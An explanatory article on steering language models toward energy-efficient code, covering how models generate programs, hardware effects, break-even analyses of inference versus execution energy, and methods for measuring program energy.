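# Energy-aware and quality-aware code generation: steering language models toward efficient programs for given hardware

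## What it means for a code model to be energy-aware

Energy-aware code generation is the use of a language model to write programs that give the right output and use little electricity when they run. A language model is a computer system that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its training text includes code, so it can continue a half-finished program or write a whole one from a plain-English description. Developers in 2026 reported that AI had generated about 52 percent of their code, according to a figure in Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues' *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting* (2026).

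Researchers have judged these models mainly by whether their code works, and by that standard the models have improved greatly. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, traces success on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, from single digits to more than 95 percent. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), which reviews 628 studies and adds new experiments, reports that by September 2026 the leading system had reached 97 percent on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects. Among thirteen current models that Kadam compared, the more capable ones wrote code that was more secure and easier to maintain, but no more efficient. Code does not seem to become more efficient simply because models improve, which is the reason for trying to steer them toward efficiency.

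### How a model writes a program

Suppose a user asks a code model to find two numbers in a list that add up to a given target. The model reads this request, called the prompt, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. It repeats these steps until it picks a token that marks the end. Unless someone has connected the model to a computer that runs code, it has no measurements of the program it has written.

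Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each pick. The software divides every score by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a token with score s gets a probability proportional to exp(s/T). Suppose that only two tokens are plausible at the start of the pair-sum program: one that opens an empty table, with score 2, and one that opens a loop, with score 1. The model picks the table 73 percent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 percent of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score. One early token can settle which method the whole program uses, so the same prompt can yield an efficient program on one attempt and an inefficient one on the next. Because of this variation, Rekhi and colleagues drew ten programs from each model for every problem and prompt. Two of the ten models they studied, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8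 Flash, have no applicable temperature setting.

Tests then check whether the program is correct by comparing its output on given inputs with the known right answers. Rekhi and colleagues counted a Python program as correct only if it passed every test, including 100 large ones, within 120 seconds, a limit that catches only very wasteful programs. The share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt is its pass@1. This measure of functional correctness is only as reliable as the tests. Kadam reports that when the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9 percent.

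### Two correct programs for one problem

The most direct way to find the pair is to try every pair. The program adds the first number to each number after it, then does the same with the second number, and so on until a sum matches. A list of n numbers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of 10,000 numbers takes 49,995,000 sums in the worst case, where the matching pair comes last.

The other program goes through the list once and keeps a lookup table of the numbers it has passed. It subtracts each number from the target and looks up the result in the table. If the target is 100 and the current number is 37, it looks for 63. If 63 is in the table, the program has its pair; otherwise it stores 37 and moves on. In the worst case this takes 10,000 lookups and 9,999 insertions, or 19,999 table operations. Both programs return a correct answer, and both would pass a set of tests.

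A table operation takes more work than adding two numbers and comparing the result, because the processor has to compute where in the table to look and then fetch what is stored there. Even if each operation takes 20 times as much work as checking a pair, the table program does the equivalent of about 400,000 checks, compared with 50 million for the program that checks pairs. In exchange, it needs extra memory for at least one table entry per stored number.

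### Energy, and which energy

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. Energy in joules is average power multiplied by time in seconds, so a processor that draws 50 watts for two seconds uses 100 joules.

Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that a processor core draws 20 watts, checks a billion pairs a second and takes 20 nanoseconds for a table operation. The all-pairs program then runs for 0.05 seconds and uses 1 joule. The table program runs for 0.0004 seconds and uses 0.008 joules, 125 times less.

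Time and energy fall together here because power stays the same. In *It's Not Easy Being Green*, Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) found that energy was also directly proportional to running time across programming languages, once they accounted for how many processor cores each program kept busy. Yet Masthan Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models*, a review of 18 studies, caution that a shorter running time does not necessarily mean less energy. Both can be true because extra cores can shorten the running time while drawing more power. If the all-pairs program splits its work over eight cores, it finishes in an eighth of the time, but with each core drawing 20 watts it still uses 1 joule. The energy saved depends on how much power the extra cores add.

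All of this is execution energy, the energy a program uses each time it runs. The model that writes the program also uses electricity, called inference energy. In *Green Code or Costly Code?*, Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026) measured both. They had eleven openly available models solve the 1,000 problems of EffiBench, a benchmark that pairs each problem with a fast solution by a human programmer, and then revise each program over five rounds. With default settings, the whole job took 0.87 to 6.43 million joules, depending on the model, or roughly 870 to 6,430 joules per problem. One run of a finished program uses far less. In the worst case they found, generated code used 1.48 joules more per run than the human solution, an excess of 638 percent, which implies that the human solution used about a quarter of a joule.

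Inference uses energy once for each program or revision, and the amount grows with the length of the text the model produces, including any reasoning before the code. Execution uses energy on every run. The two also usually happen on different hardware. In measurements by Emami and colleagues, GPUs used 69 to 82 percent of the energy for writing and revising code, while the finished programs ran on a CPU. An "energy-efficient code model" could mean a model that uses little energy or one whose programs use little energy, and a small model that uses little energy may well write wasteful code. Here, "energy-aware" refers to the energy used by the programs.

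### What the machine contributes

A program's energy cost depends on both its text and the hardware platform, which here includes the processor, the memory, any accelerator, and the compiler or interpreter that turns the text into machine instructions. FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024), a set of course slides, illustrates the scale of the effect with running times for successive versions of one multiplication of two large tables of numbers. The arithmetic stays the same, but the running time drops from 21,042 seconds (nearly six hours) in plain Python to 0.39 seconds.

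Part of the gain comes from how the program uses memory. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the cores, and goes to the slower main memory only when the cache lacks what it needs. Reordering the loops in the C version so that the program read neighbouring numbers one after another cut the time from 1,156 seconds to 178. Accessing main memory also takes more energy. According to *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026), an arithmetic operation on an older generation of chips takes 0.4 to 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a cache access 10 to 100, and a main-memory access 1,300 to 2,600. On newer chips, arithmetic takes less energy, but a main-memory access still takes about 1,300 picojoules.

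Despite those ratios, memory used only 2 to 8 percent as much energy as the processor in the programs that van Kempen and colleagues measured. Caches serve most requests when a program reuses its data well. A core also keeps drawing power while it waits for memory, so much of the extra energy from a cache miss comes from the longer running time.

A compiler can translate a program literally or rearrange it to run faster. Turning on rearrangement cut the multiplication from 178 seconds to 55, and spreading the loops over the machine's processor cores cut it to 3. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, accounted for most of the remaining speedup. They cut the time from 1.3 seconds to 0.7 when the compiler inserted them and to 0.39 when programmers chose them by hand. The slides give times but not energy use, and the step to many cores probably cut energy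 by a smaller factor than time, for the reason given above.

The interpreter also affects energy use. Python normally lets only one thread, or strand of work, execute Python code at a time. In *Unlocking Python's Cores*, Montoya Salazar (2026) ran identical programs with and without this restriction on a six-core processor. Without it, programs that could divide their work into independent parts finished up to four times faster and used proportionally less energy, while single-threaded programs used 13 to 43 percent more energy.

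The last feature is the accelerator, a separate processor for one kind of work. The most common is the graphics processor, or GPU, which performs thousands of similar calculations side by side. It has its own memory, and for a list of 10,000 numbers, moving the data there could well take more time and energy than running the whole table program.

### Energy-aware, quality-aware and hardware-aware

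A code model is energy-aware if it takes the energy use of its code into account because someone asked or trained it to. The pair-sum problem is common on programming websites, so a model that has seen it many times in training may write the efficient lookup table whatever the prompt contains. Energy plays no part in that choice, and the model may still write a double loop for an unfamiliar problem. This complicates testing on published problems, since Rekhi and colleagues think their models had probably already seen most of the benchmark's problems and solutions. A fairer check is to compare the same model with and without the request or training, and see whether its correct programs use less energy.

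A quality-aware model also accounts for properties beyond passing tests, such as speed, memory use, readability and security. Kadam uses four of the nine software quality characteristics in the international standard ISO/IEC 25010: correctness, maintainability, performance efficiency and security. Performance efficiency there means running time and memory use, so a model could do well on all four without anyone measuring the energy its code uses.

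A hardware-aware model takes into account the platform on which the program will run. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey of systems that write GPU code, describes standard language models as hardware-agnostic and lists systems that compensate by putting details such as the cache size into the prompt. *CodegenBench* (2026), a comparison of nine models on three platforms, found the sharpest drop in performance on Sunway, a Chinese supercomputer architecture with little public documentation.

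The pair-sum problem shows that a model can be quality-aware without being energy-aware. A model trained to write clear and secure code may well produce the all-pairs program, which is a few lines long, needs no extra memory and behaves predictably. That program uses 1 joule, when 0.008 joules would be enough.

Conversely, a model steered only toward low energy use may write a lookup table with a simple, predictable rule for where each number goes. An attacker who knows the rule can send 10,000 numbers that all belong in the same place. Each lookup must then search the earlier entries one by one, and the total climbs back toward 50 million steps. The program uses little energy on ordinary input but has a security flaw.

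A hardware-aware model might keep the all-pairs method but run it on eight cores, with vector instructions that check eight pairs at once. On the assumed figures, this program finishes in 0.0008 seconds, twice the time of the table program, but uses about 0.125 joules, nearly 16 times as much energy. An energy-aware model that ignores hardware can wrongly choose the table program for short lists. For ten numbers, checking all 45 pairs takes 45 nanoseconds, while the table program's 19 operations take 380 nanoseconds. The two methods break even at around 80 numbers on this imaginary machine, but that point would change with slower memory or wider vector instructions.

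After experimenting with Code Llama, Meta's code-writing model, Cursaru, Duits and colleagues concluded in *A Controlled Experiment on the Energy Efficiency of the Source Code* (2024) that the field needs energy-aware or quality-aware models that consider both the programming problem and a candidate hardware platform.

### Four ways to steer a model

Developers and researchers can act on a model at four points, which correspond closely to the stages by which Kadam sorts the literature:

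- Prompting changes the request, for instance by adding a sentence that asks for low energy use or names the processor.
- Sampling has the model write several programs for the same request; a test run discards the wrong ones and keeps the one that measures best.
- Feedback runs the program, records where its time, memory or energy goes, and returns that record, known as a profile, to the model for a revision.
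- Training changes the model itself, through examples of efficient programs or through a reward for programs that measure well.

The approaches differ in how much energy they use and when they use it. A longer prompt adds a little to each request, though a prompt that sets off lengthy reasoning adds more. Generating ten programs uses roughly ten times as much energy as generating one, and every round of feedback adds another call to the model and the runs needed to measure the program. Training uses energy in advance, which is spread over every program the model later writes. It also has the least evidence on energy so far. Masthan Ali and colleagues found that energy-aware fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for this purpose, is largely unexplored.

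## Deciding whether efficient code is worth its cost

Language models write a large and growing share of new code, and that code runs many times, so any waste in it recurs. The people who train and test the models reward correct answers regardless of how much energy the code uses, although more efficient versions of the same programs exist. Steering models toward those versions cuts total electricity use if producing them takes less energy than they save. That condition is the least certain part of the argument for energy-aware models, and it depends on how often a program runs and what it replaces.

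### How much code models write, and how often it runs

Google has an unusually precise record of how much code models write, because its editing tools log whether a person or a model produced each byte. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) used this log to track 3.52 million code changes over a year. The AI-generated share of submitted code rose from 29 percent in April 2025 to 69 percent in March 2026. In April 2026, Google (2026) reported that AI generated 75 percent of all its new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approve this code.

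Figures for the rest of the industry are rougher. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025 (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Rekhi and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 30 million changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, which attributed about 29 percent of US developers' Python functions to AI by the end of 2024.

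Estimating how often this code runs is harder. Google's code serves products that billions of people use every day, but many scripts run only once, and there seem to be no figures for how runs are spread across programs.

No one appears to have measured how much electricity generated code uses in total. Rekhi and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, but that total also covers storage, networking, the AI models and all the code that people wrote. The closest evidence comes from Tran and colleagues, who compared about 6,000 mostly AI-generated C++ functions with about 6,000 that people had mostly typed. Both groups had been edited a similar amount. By early 2026, processor use had grown to about 1.31 times its starting level for the AI-heavy functions and 1.25 times for the human ones, a difference of roughly 5 percent. The difference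 in memory use was about 8 percent.

Differences in the source code may explain this. Models wrote about twice as many loops as people did, called the optimised standard libraries less often, and more often copied data that the program could have passed directly. However, processor time does not directly measure energy use. The comparison is also observational, so engineers may have used AI more often for functions that were going to grow anyway.

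### What tests reward

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why correct code so often wastes resources. Developers tune language models for correctness and report progress on it, and the models learn from human code, which rarely puts performance first. The researchers collected 9,455 correct solutions from 13 models in seven programming languages, and compared solutions only when they solved the same problem in the same language. On 99 LeetCode programming exercises, twelve of the models passed more than 90 percent of their attempts, but correct programs from the slowest model took 1.6 times as long on average as those from the fastest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a set of ten more demanding programs, the gap was 3.6 times.

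Some models already write faster versions on the first attempt, and they aren't always the expensive ones. GPT-6 Astra cost less than half as much per correct LeetCode solution as either of the two most expensive models, and neither of those produced faster code. A developer can sometimes get a more efficient program just by choosing another model.

Getting more efficient code from a given model is harder. Tran and colleagues took 50 C++ functions with known inefficiencies, deleted the bodies and had a coding agent write them again. They scored each rewrite on processor instructions and memory, giving it 1 if it did better than the original, 0.5 if it matched it and 0 if it did worse. The average score was 0.294 with plain instructions and 0.385, or 31 percent higher, when the prompt named the specific inefficiencies to avoid. Even with the more specific prompt, the rewrites did worse than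 the originals more often than they did better, since the average was below 0.5.

### Counting the runs

An efficient program that takes a lot of energy to produce has to run many times before it pays for itself. The break-even point is the number of runs at which it does. Emami and colleagues compute it for a whole set of problems at once:

N = E / (n × s)

Here E is the inference energy for the whole job, n is the number of problems for which the model produced a working program, and s is the energy saved per run, meaning the average execution energy of the human solutions minus that of the model's programs. If s is zero or negative, there is no break-even point because the model's programs save no energy to offset E.

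In one row of their results, GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model with 10 billion parameters, used 474,000 joules to write and revise programs for 1,000 problems, with its answers limited to 1,024 tokens. It solved 9 percent of them, so n is 90. Its programs saved 0.05 joules per run, so the break-even point is 474,000 / (90 × 0.05), or about 105,000 runs of each program.

The divisor n should count only the working programs. Dividing by all 1,000 problems would give about 9,500 runs, eleven times too few, because the 910 failures used energy but save none. Including the energy spent on failures, each working program took about 5,300 joules to produce.

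Whether 105,000 runs is a lot depends on the program. A script that runs once a night would take 288 years to run that many times, while a function that a web service calls ten times a second would take about three hours.

### The eleven-model study

That row comes from the fullest test of the last premise so far. Emami and colleagues ran the eleven models, which have 3 to 35 billion parameters, on their own server so they could measure inference energy directly. They tested each model in four settings, for a total of 44 configurations. The default setting used temperature 0 and a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. Each of the other three changed one thing, either the temperature to 0.5, the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) to 64,000 tokens, or the answer limit to 1,024 tokens.

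The team first repaired EffiBench's faulty tests. In each of the five revision rounds, the model received measurements of its program's running time and memory use. The team compared the model's programs with top-rated human solutions from LeetCode's discussion forum. They repeated every inference job four times and ran each finished program 60 times.

In 38 of the 44 configurations, the revised code used 6 to 638 percent more energy per run than the human solutions, so it never breaks even. The other six configurations needed a median of about 210,000 runs to break even, with a range from 100,000 to 840,000.

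| Configuration | Problems solved, of 1,000 | Inference energy (million joules) | Saved per run (joules) | Approximate runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, 1,024-token limit | 90 | 0.474 | 0.05 | 105,000 |
| Nemotron-Nano, 1,024-token limit | 125 | 0.784 | 0.06 | 105,000 |
| Nemotron-Cascade, 1,024-token limit | 48 | 0.638 | 0.02 | 665,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, temperature 0.5 | 802 | 6.425 | 0.05 | 160,000 |
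| Qwen3.5-27B, 1,024-token limit | 798 | 5.477 | 0.03 | 229,000 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 64,000-token context | 809 | 6.496 | 0.02 | 401,000 |

The last column applies the formula to the published savings, which Emami and colleagues round to two decimals, so its values only approximate their figures.

Three of the six savings come from configurations that solved fewer than 13 percent of the problems. Halving the answer limit cut average inference energy from 2.17 to 1.54 million joules, but it also sharply reduced correctness for some models, probably because they reached the limit before completing the program. A developer is unlikely to choose a model that fails nine times in ten to save 0.05 joules.

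Those three are also hard to trust because Emami and colleagues define the human average as the mean "over the benchmark", which could mean all 1,000 problems or only those that the model solved. If it means all of them, a model that solves only the easy ones, whose programs probably take little energy to run, would seem to save energy even if its programs were no more efficient than the human ones.

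The other three savings are more believable, since Qwen3.5-27B solved about 80 percent of the problems. But it also used the most inference energy of any model, and under default settings its code used more energy than the human solutions. A related model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, solved nearly as many problems (78.6 percent against 81.0) with 2.31 million joules of inference energy instead of 6.43 million. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only part of the network for each token, which makes the numerator of the formula much smaller. But its programs still used at least 6 percent more energy than the human ones, so there was no saving to put in the denominator.

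### Similar running times, very different energy

After revision under default settings, the models' programs took between 0.95 and 1.05 times as long to run as the human solutions, yet most of them used far more energy.

In the most extreme case, programs from Ministral-3B with the shorter context window ran in 0.95 times the human programs' time but used 7.4 times the energy. The processor would have had to draw nearly eight times as much power on average. Nemotron-Nano with the 1,024-token limit is an anomaly in the other direction. Its programs took 2.5 times as long as the human ones but used slightly less energy.

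Emami and colleagues conclude that making code faster and making it use less energy are not always the same goal. They attribute the mismatch to the energy used to generate the code, but that does not affect how much energy a finished program uses per run, so it cannot explain why programs with nearly equal running times differ so much in energy. They also do not report the programs' power draw or thread counts, so readers cannot check whether some programs kept more processor cores busy.

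The times and energy figures came from separate runs with different tools. A line-by-line profiler timed the programs. For energy, a tool called Metrion read the processor's energy counters once a second and divided the total among the programs running at the time. In a footnote, the team reports finding a bug in Metrion and repeating the inference runs with a corrected version, but does not mention the execution runs. This doesn't prove that the energy figures are wrong, but it leaves the cause of the gap unknown and makes the 638 percent figure a poor guide to generated code in general.

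The pessimistic conclusion doesn't depend on that figure, though. Suppose energy had been proportional to running time. Programs from Ministral-3B under default settings ran 5.4 percent faster than the human ones, so each would have saved about 0.0125 joules per run, out of roughly a quarter of a joule. The model used 0.871 million joules to solve 327 problems, or about 2,660 joules each, so a program would again need more than 200,000 runs (2,660 / 0.0125) to save as much energy as the model used to write it. Even a real improvement takes this many runs because the programs use so little energy.

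### Compared with what?

An earlier study, *When Faster Isn't Greener* by Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, reached a more hopeful result. It tested eight ways of having a model optimise code, using five models and 118 short programming tasks. Its formula divides the energy spent on optimising a program by the energy saved per run compared with the model's own first draft.

The lowest break-even point was 74 runs, for a program whose energy use fell from 318 joules per run to 2.6 after optimisation. The same setup, in which DeepSeek-R1-14B evolved a population of candidate programs over several rounds, roughly halved energy use across all tasks. However, it used about 189,000 joules per optimised program, so it needed 220,324 runs to break even. A smaller model, told to keep its reasoning to very short notes, saved only 13 percent but broke even after 24,016 runs. Stopping early also lowered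 the break-even point. For one method that generated ten programs per round, it was about 156,000 runs after two rounds of optimisation and 310,000 after four.

These averages are somewhat optimistic because Coignion and colleagues left out cases where the "optimised" program used more energy than the draft, treating the break-even point as undefined. This happened with about 20 to 27 percent of the correct programs, depending on the method. Suppose revising ten programs takes 1,000 joules each, and eight of them then save 0.1 joules per run while the other two use 0.2 joules more. The eight improved programs each break even after 10,000 runs, but the whole batch breaks even only after each program has run 25,000 times. If a developer measures the results and keeps the original drafts of the two that got worse, the batch breaks even after 12,500 runs of each program.

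The choice of baseline makes a larger difference. Emami and colleagues also compared their revised programs with the same models' first drafts. Revision reduced energy use in 34 of the 44 configurations, and the average saving was 0.09 joules per run. Under default settings the models used about 4,300 joules per solved problem, so on these averages a revised program must run very roughly 48,000 times to save that much energy compared with the first draft. The revised programs still used an average of 0.36 joules more than the human solutions, so on average they never recover that energy compared with those.

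The right baseline is the program that would otherwise have run. If a model's draft is already in service, the baseline is that draft, and only the energy for revising it should count, because the energy for writing it has already been used. If a good human solution is easy to find online, as it is for most LeetCode problems, the baseline is that solution. Emami and colleagues compare against top-rated submissions, which they acknowledge is a demanding standard because these are better than what an average developer writes. They also don't count the energy used by the person who wrote the human solution. Counting it could favour the model only for programs that run a few times, because the 38 losing configurations use extra energy on every run.

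Both studies tested optimisation on small programs, which makes s small, and mostly through repeated rounds of revision, which makes E large. Neither therefore shows that energy-aware code generation is futile. If an instruction in the prompt added 100 joules of inference energy and saved the same 0.05 joules per run, it would recover that energy after 2,000 runs.

The calculation also changes for larger programs. Hunner (2026), a developer, cites another programmer's estimate that heavy use of a coding agent takes about 1,300 watt-hours a day, or 4.7 million joules. Saving that much at 0.05 joules per run would take 94 million runs. But if the agent spent the day cutting the power use of a service that draws 1,000 watts around the clock by 5 percent, the energy saved would match what the agent used in 26 hours of running the service.

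Neither team counts the energy used to train the models or manufacture the hardware. Including it would raise the break-even points. Coignion and colleagues also warn of a rebound. If optimising code becomes quick and cheap, developers may do it far more often, and total energy use could rise.

### Whether compilers already do this

Compilers already make code efficient while using almost no energy, which may leave little for a model to save on small programs. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows a model where a program spends its time and offers it a catalogue of 43 known optimisations. On short C++ problems, ordinary compiler optimisation was a strong competitor to this system.

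Compilers rearrange a program's steps but generally keep the method the programmer chose, so a compiler would not turn the all-pairs search from the pair-sum problem into a lookup table. Google's C++ is also compiled, yet its AI-heavy functions still grew more in processor use and memory than the human ones.

Peng and colleagues also tested five large Java applications, where their system improved energy use by an average factor of 1.24 and running time by 1.54, compared with 1.08 and 1.01 for the compiler. Much of the improvement came from one application, BioJava, where the model split the work across processor cores and improved energy use by a factor of 2.15. If 1.24 is a simple average over the five, the other four hardly improved. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can occasionally make a large change that a compiler would not attempt than that models generally beat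 compilers.

Emami and colleagues tested only Python, which is interpreted, and expect that the gap between generated and human code may narrow in compiled languages. A fair break-even calculation for a compiled language would measure both programs with compiler optimisation on. Otherwise the model gets credit for savings the compiler would have made anyway.

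## Measuring the energy a program uses

Emami and colleagues found six savings, each between 0.02 and 0.06 joules per run. A server that draws 190 watts uses 0.06 joules in about a third of a millisecond, and the energy counters inside its processor update only about once a millisecond. Researchers can't measure such a small saving from a single run, so they repeat the run many times under controlled conditions.

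### The procedure

1. Confirm that the program gives the right output on the input that the measurement will use. Rua and colleagues accepted programs for one of their two problem sets after checking them on small inputs. When they later checked all 735 at full size, two simulations of the planets gave wrong results because they started Jupiter in the wrong place.
2. Fix the machine, the compiler and its settings, and compile the program before the measurement starts.
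3. Leave the machine idle for a few seconds and record how much power it draws.
4. Run the program again and again until the batch lasts more than a second, and read the energy used.
5. Subtract the energy that the idle machine would have used in the same time, and divide by the number of runs.
6. Let the processor cool before measuring the next program.
7. Repeat the whole measurement several times, and report the spread along with the average.

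Step 5 gives the net energy per run:

E = (E_total − P_idle × t) / k

A program's net energy per run is (E_total − P_idle × t) / k, where E_total is the energy reading for a batch of runs, t is the batch's duration, k is the number of runs, and P_idle is the machine's idle power. Suppose the idle machine uses 60 joules in 3 seconds, so P_idle is 20 watts. Program A then runs 40 times in 2 seconds, and the reading is 100 joules. Its net energy is (100 − 20 × 2) / 40, or 1.5 joules per run. Program B takes 2.4 seconds for 40 runs and the reading is 108 joules, so its net energy is also 1.5 joules per run. Without subtracting idle energy, the results would be 2.5 joules for A and 2.7 for B, and B would appear to use 8 percent more energy.

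The subtraction also makes the result sensitive to errors in the idle power. If the true idle power were 22 watts, A's net energy would be 1.4 joules, so an error of about 10 percent in the idle power changes the result by about 7 percent.

Three teams carried out these steps in different ways:

| | Rekhi and colleagues | Emami and colleagues | Rua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | perf, a Linux tool that reads the processor's counters | Metrion, which divides counter readings among programs | CodeCarbon, reading the processor's counters |
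| Batch | 30 runs in Python, 40 in C++ | 60 runs in one open Python interpreter | Repeated calls for about a second, or one long program |
| Condition for starting | 3-second pause | 15-second pause, processor at 50 to 60 °C, load below 50 percent | No core more than 60 percent busy |
| Idle power | Subtracted | Recorded separately | Kept in the reading |
| Average taken over | 2 batches | The 60 runs | 7 measurements |

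Rua and colleagues did not subtract idle power from their readings because it made up only 2 to 3 percent of a reading on their small two-core machine, and subtracting it would have changed comparisons by about 1 percent at most. On a large server, idle power can be most of the reading.

### When a small difference is a tie

Repeated measurements of a program's energy use vary. Rua and colleagues measured each program seven times, and the standard deviation was typically 2.8 percent on LeetCode exercises. The 95 percent margin of error for an average of seven measurements is 2.45 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of seven, or 2.6 percent in this case.

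If program A averages 1.00 joule and program B averages 1.02, each with a margin of 3 percent, the margin on their difference is about 4.2 percent. This is √2 times the margin on one average, because the two errors are independent and sometimes offset each other. The 2 percent difference is inside that margin, so the programs count as tied. Rua and colleagues apply this rule when they rank models, treating energy readings on the LeetCode exercises as equal if they are within 3.7 percent of each other.

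Telling A and B apart would require a margin of error below about 1.4 percent on each average. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so that would take about 4.5 times as many, or roughly 32 instead of seven.

Repeating a measurement does not correct for an instrument that consistently reads too low. If the instrument reads 25 percent low for every program, comparisons between programs are still valid. But if it reads low only for programs that use a lot of memory, a program that uses more energy can appear to use less.

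### Meters, counters and estimates

An external power meter measures all the power a machine draws. Cursaru and colleagues wired one to the power pins of a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, plugged a workstation into a household meter costing less than 10 euros and pointed a camera at the display. A meter's reading includes the fans and power-supply losses, which instruments inside the machine don't measure, but it cannot separate the power used by one component or program from that used by another.

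Most studies instead read RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), a set of energy counters that Intel has built into its processors since 2011. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (Diamond and Stoico, 2026) describes separate counters for the whole processor package, its cores, the integrated graphics and the memory, though not every machine has all of them. A tool reads a counter before and after the batch and takes the difference. RAPL needs no extra equipment, but it leaves out disks and network connections. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) cautions that it may therefore give incomplete measurements for programs that move a lot of data.

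According to *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026), RAPL is widely regarded as one of the most accurate ways to measure processor energy. However, slides from Polytechnique Montréal (2026) report that RAPL underestimates energy by 20 to 30 percent for every type of instruction tested, across several processor generations. A constant shortfall cancels out when researchers compare two programs on one machine, but it makes break-even points look too high, because a saving that RAPL measures as 0.05 joules would really be 0.06 to 0.07 joules.

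Some of RAPL's errors depend on the program. AMD's processors have similar counters, but *Energy Efficiency Aspects of the AMD Zen 2 Architecture* (2021) concludes that their values come from a model rather than a sensor and miss part of the energy of memory accesses. A program that uses a lookup table too large for the cache would therefore seem to use less energy than it does. The University of Maine's *DRAM RAPL Validation* found that Intel's memory readings were less accurate on idle systems than on busy ones, at least on Haswell processors from the early 2010s. In a study that includes memory, as Rekhi and colleagues' does, the idle baseline may be the least reliable reading.

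Tools can also misread correct counters. Van Kempen and colleagues found physically impossible negative energy values in the data behind a widely cited ranking of programming languages. They traced these to three faults in the measuring tool. One was that it read the counter only at the start and end of each run. The counter has a limited range and starts again from zero after about 60 seconds of heavy use, so the tool miscalculated the energy used in long runs. Their own tool reads the counter once a second.

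Taking readings much more often can slow the program being measured. When Diamond and Stoico set five common tools to take 1,000 readings a second, CodeCarbon made one benchmark run 46.75 percent longer, while the slowdown with perf never exceeded 4.3 percent. Most of these tools were not designed for that rate, and at one reading a second the slowdown is usually negligible.

CodeCarbon combines RAPL readings for the processor with the graphics processor's own power readings and an estimate for memory. Tools have to rely more on estimates when they cannot read the RAPL counters. This is common because Linux distributions have let only administrators read them since a security flaw was discovered in 2020, according to CodeCarbon's documentation page *RAPL Metrics*. The crudest estimate multiplies running time by the processor's rated power. It cannot show that a faster program used more energy,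 because it assumes constant power.

Fischer compared both kinds of estimate with the wall meter while running 50 AI models on one workstation. CodeCarbon consistently read 20 to 30 percent low, while the constant-power estimate ranged from 40 percent too low to 40 percent too high. Its errors in joules were much larger when the models ran only on the CPU, where most generated programs run, though part of that increase may be because slower runs use more energy in total. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports closer agreement for CodeCarbon, at 80 to 102 percent of the meter's readings across three machines. The size of the error therefore seems to depend on the machine, so correcting every result by a fixed 25 percent would be unsafe. Some researchers who train models avoid physical measurement by simulating a processor.

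When a machine runs several programs at once, a measuring tool has to divide the total energy among them. Metrion divides it by the number of processor cycles each program used. If the processor uses 60 joules in a second and one program accounts for three quarters of the active cycles, Metrion assigns it 45 joules. Metrion also corrects for changes in clock speed and for two threads sharing one core, which Emami and colleagues say CodeCarbon's estimates ignore. *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure* (2026), a study of blockchain software, uses SmartWatts, which instead estimates each program's share with a power model. Any such division is partly a convention, since programs share the memory, the cache and the idle power. The University of Turku's *Software-Based Meters and Measurement software* advises checking software readings against a physical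 meter, but adds that accounting for single processes is hard even then. Running nothing else on the machine avoids most of the problem.

### What can spoil a measurement

The most common difficulty is measuring very short runs. An uncertainty of one millisecond is 10 percent of a 10-millisecond run but 0.1 percent of a one-second run. Rua and colleagues discarded the energy readings of eight programs that finished in less than 50 milliseconds. *RAPL in Action* (Khan, Hirki and colleagues, 2018) lists unpredictable update times among RAPL's remaining problems.

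Repeating a short program makes the batch longer, but each repeat may restart the language's interpreter. Suppose starting Python uses 0.5 joules, and two programs then use 0.1 and 0.2 joules for their own work. The readings are 0.6 and 0.7 joules, so the first program appears to use only 14 percent less energy than the second, when its own work uses half as much. Some languages also compile parts of a program while it runs, which makes the first run slow. Van Kempen and colleagues found that the first run of a Java program that draws fractals took 2.7 times as long as the average over 15 runs. Rua and colleagues let each LeetCode solution run for about 0.45 seconds before they start measuring.

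Whether to exclude startup depends on how people will use the program. A script that runs once a night uses startup energy every time, while a web service uses it once and then handles thousands of requests.

If a test runs the same function many times in a loop and ignores the results, the compiler may delete the calculations. Rua and colleagues prevent this by combining every result into a checksum, so that the program uses all of them. In C++, they also stop the compiler from calculating the answer once and reusing it.

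A program may also store its answer on the first call and return it on later calls. One Java solution seemed to take 31 nanoseconds per call, against 2,500 for a C++ solution to the same problem. Rua and colleagues found 31 solutions, among 8,720, that kept results between calls. When they reran 30 of them with a fresh start for each call, the typical solution took about 30 times as long. The rankings hardly changed because the affected solutions belonged to only three problems, but a study of just those problems would have been badly wrong.

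A hot chip draws more power for the same work and may slow down to prevent damage, so a program measured late in a session can look worse than one measured early. Diamond and Stoico reduced this bias by waiting 30 seconds between runs and shuffling their order. Shuffling turns gradual drift into random error, which more runs can reduce.

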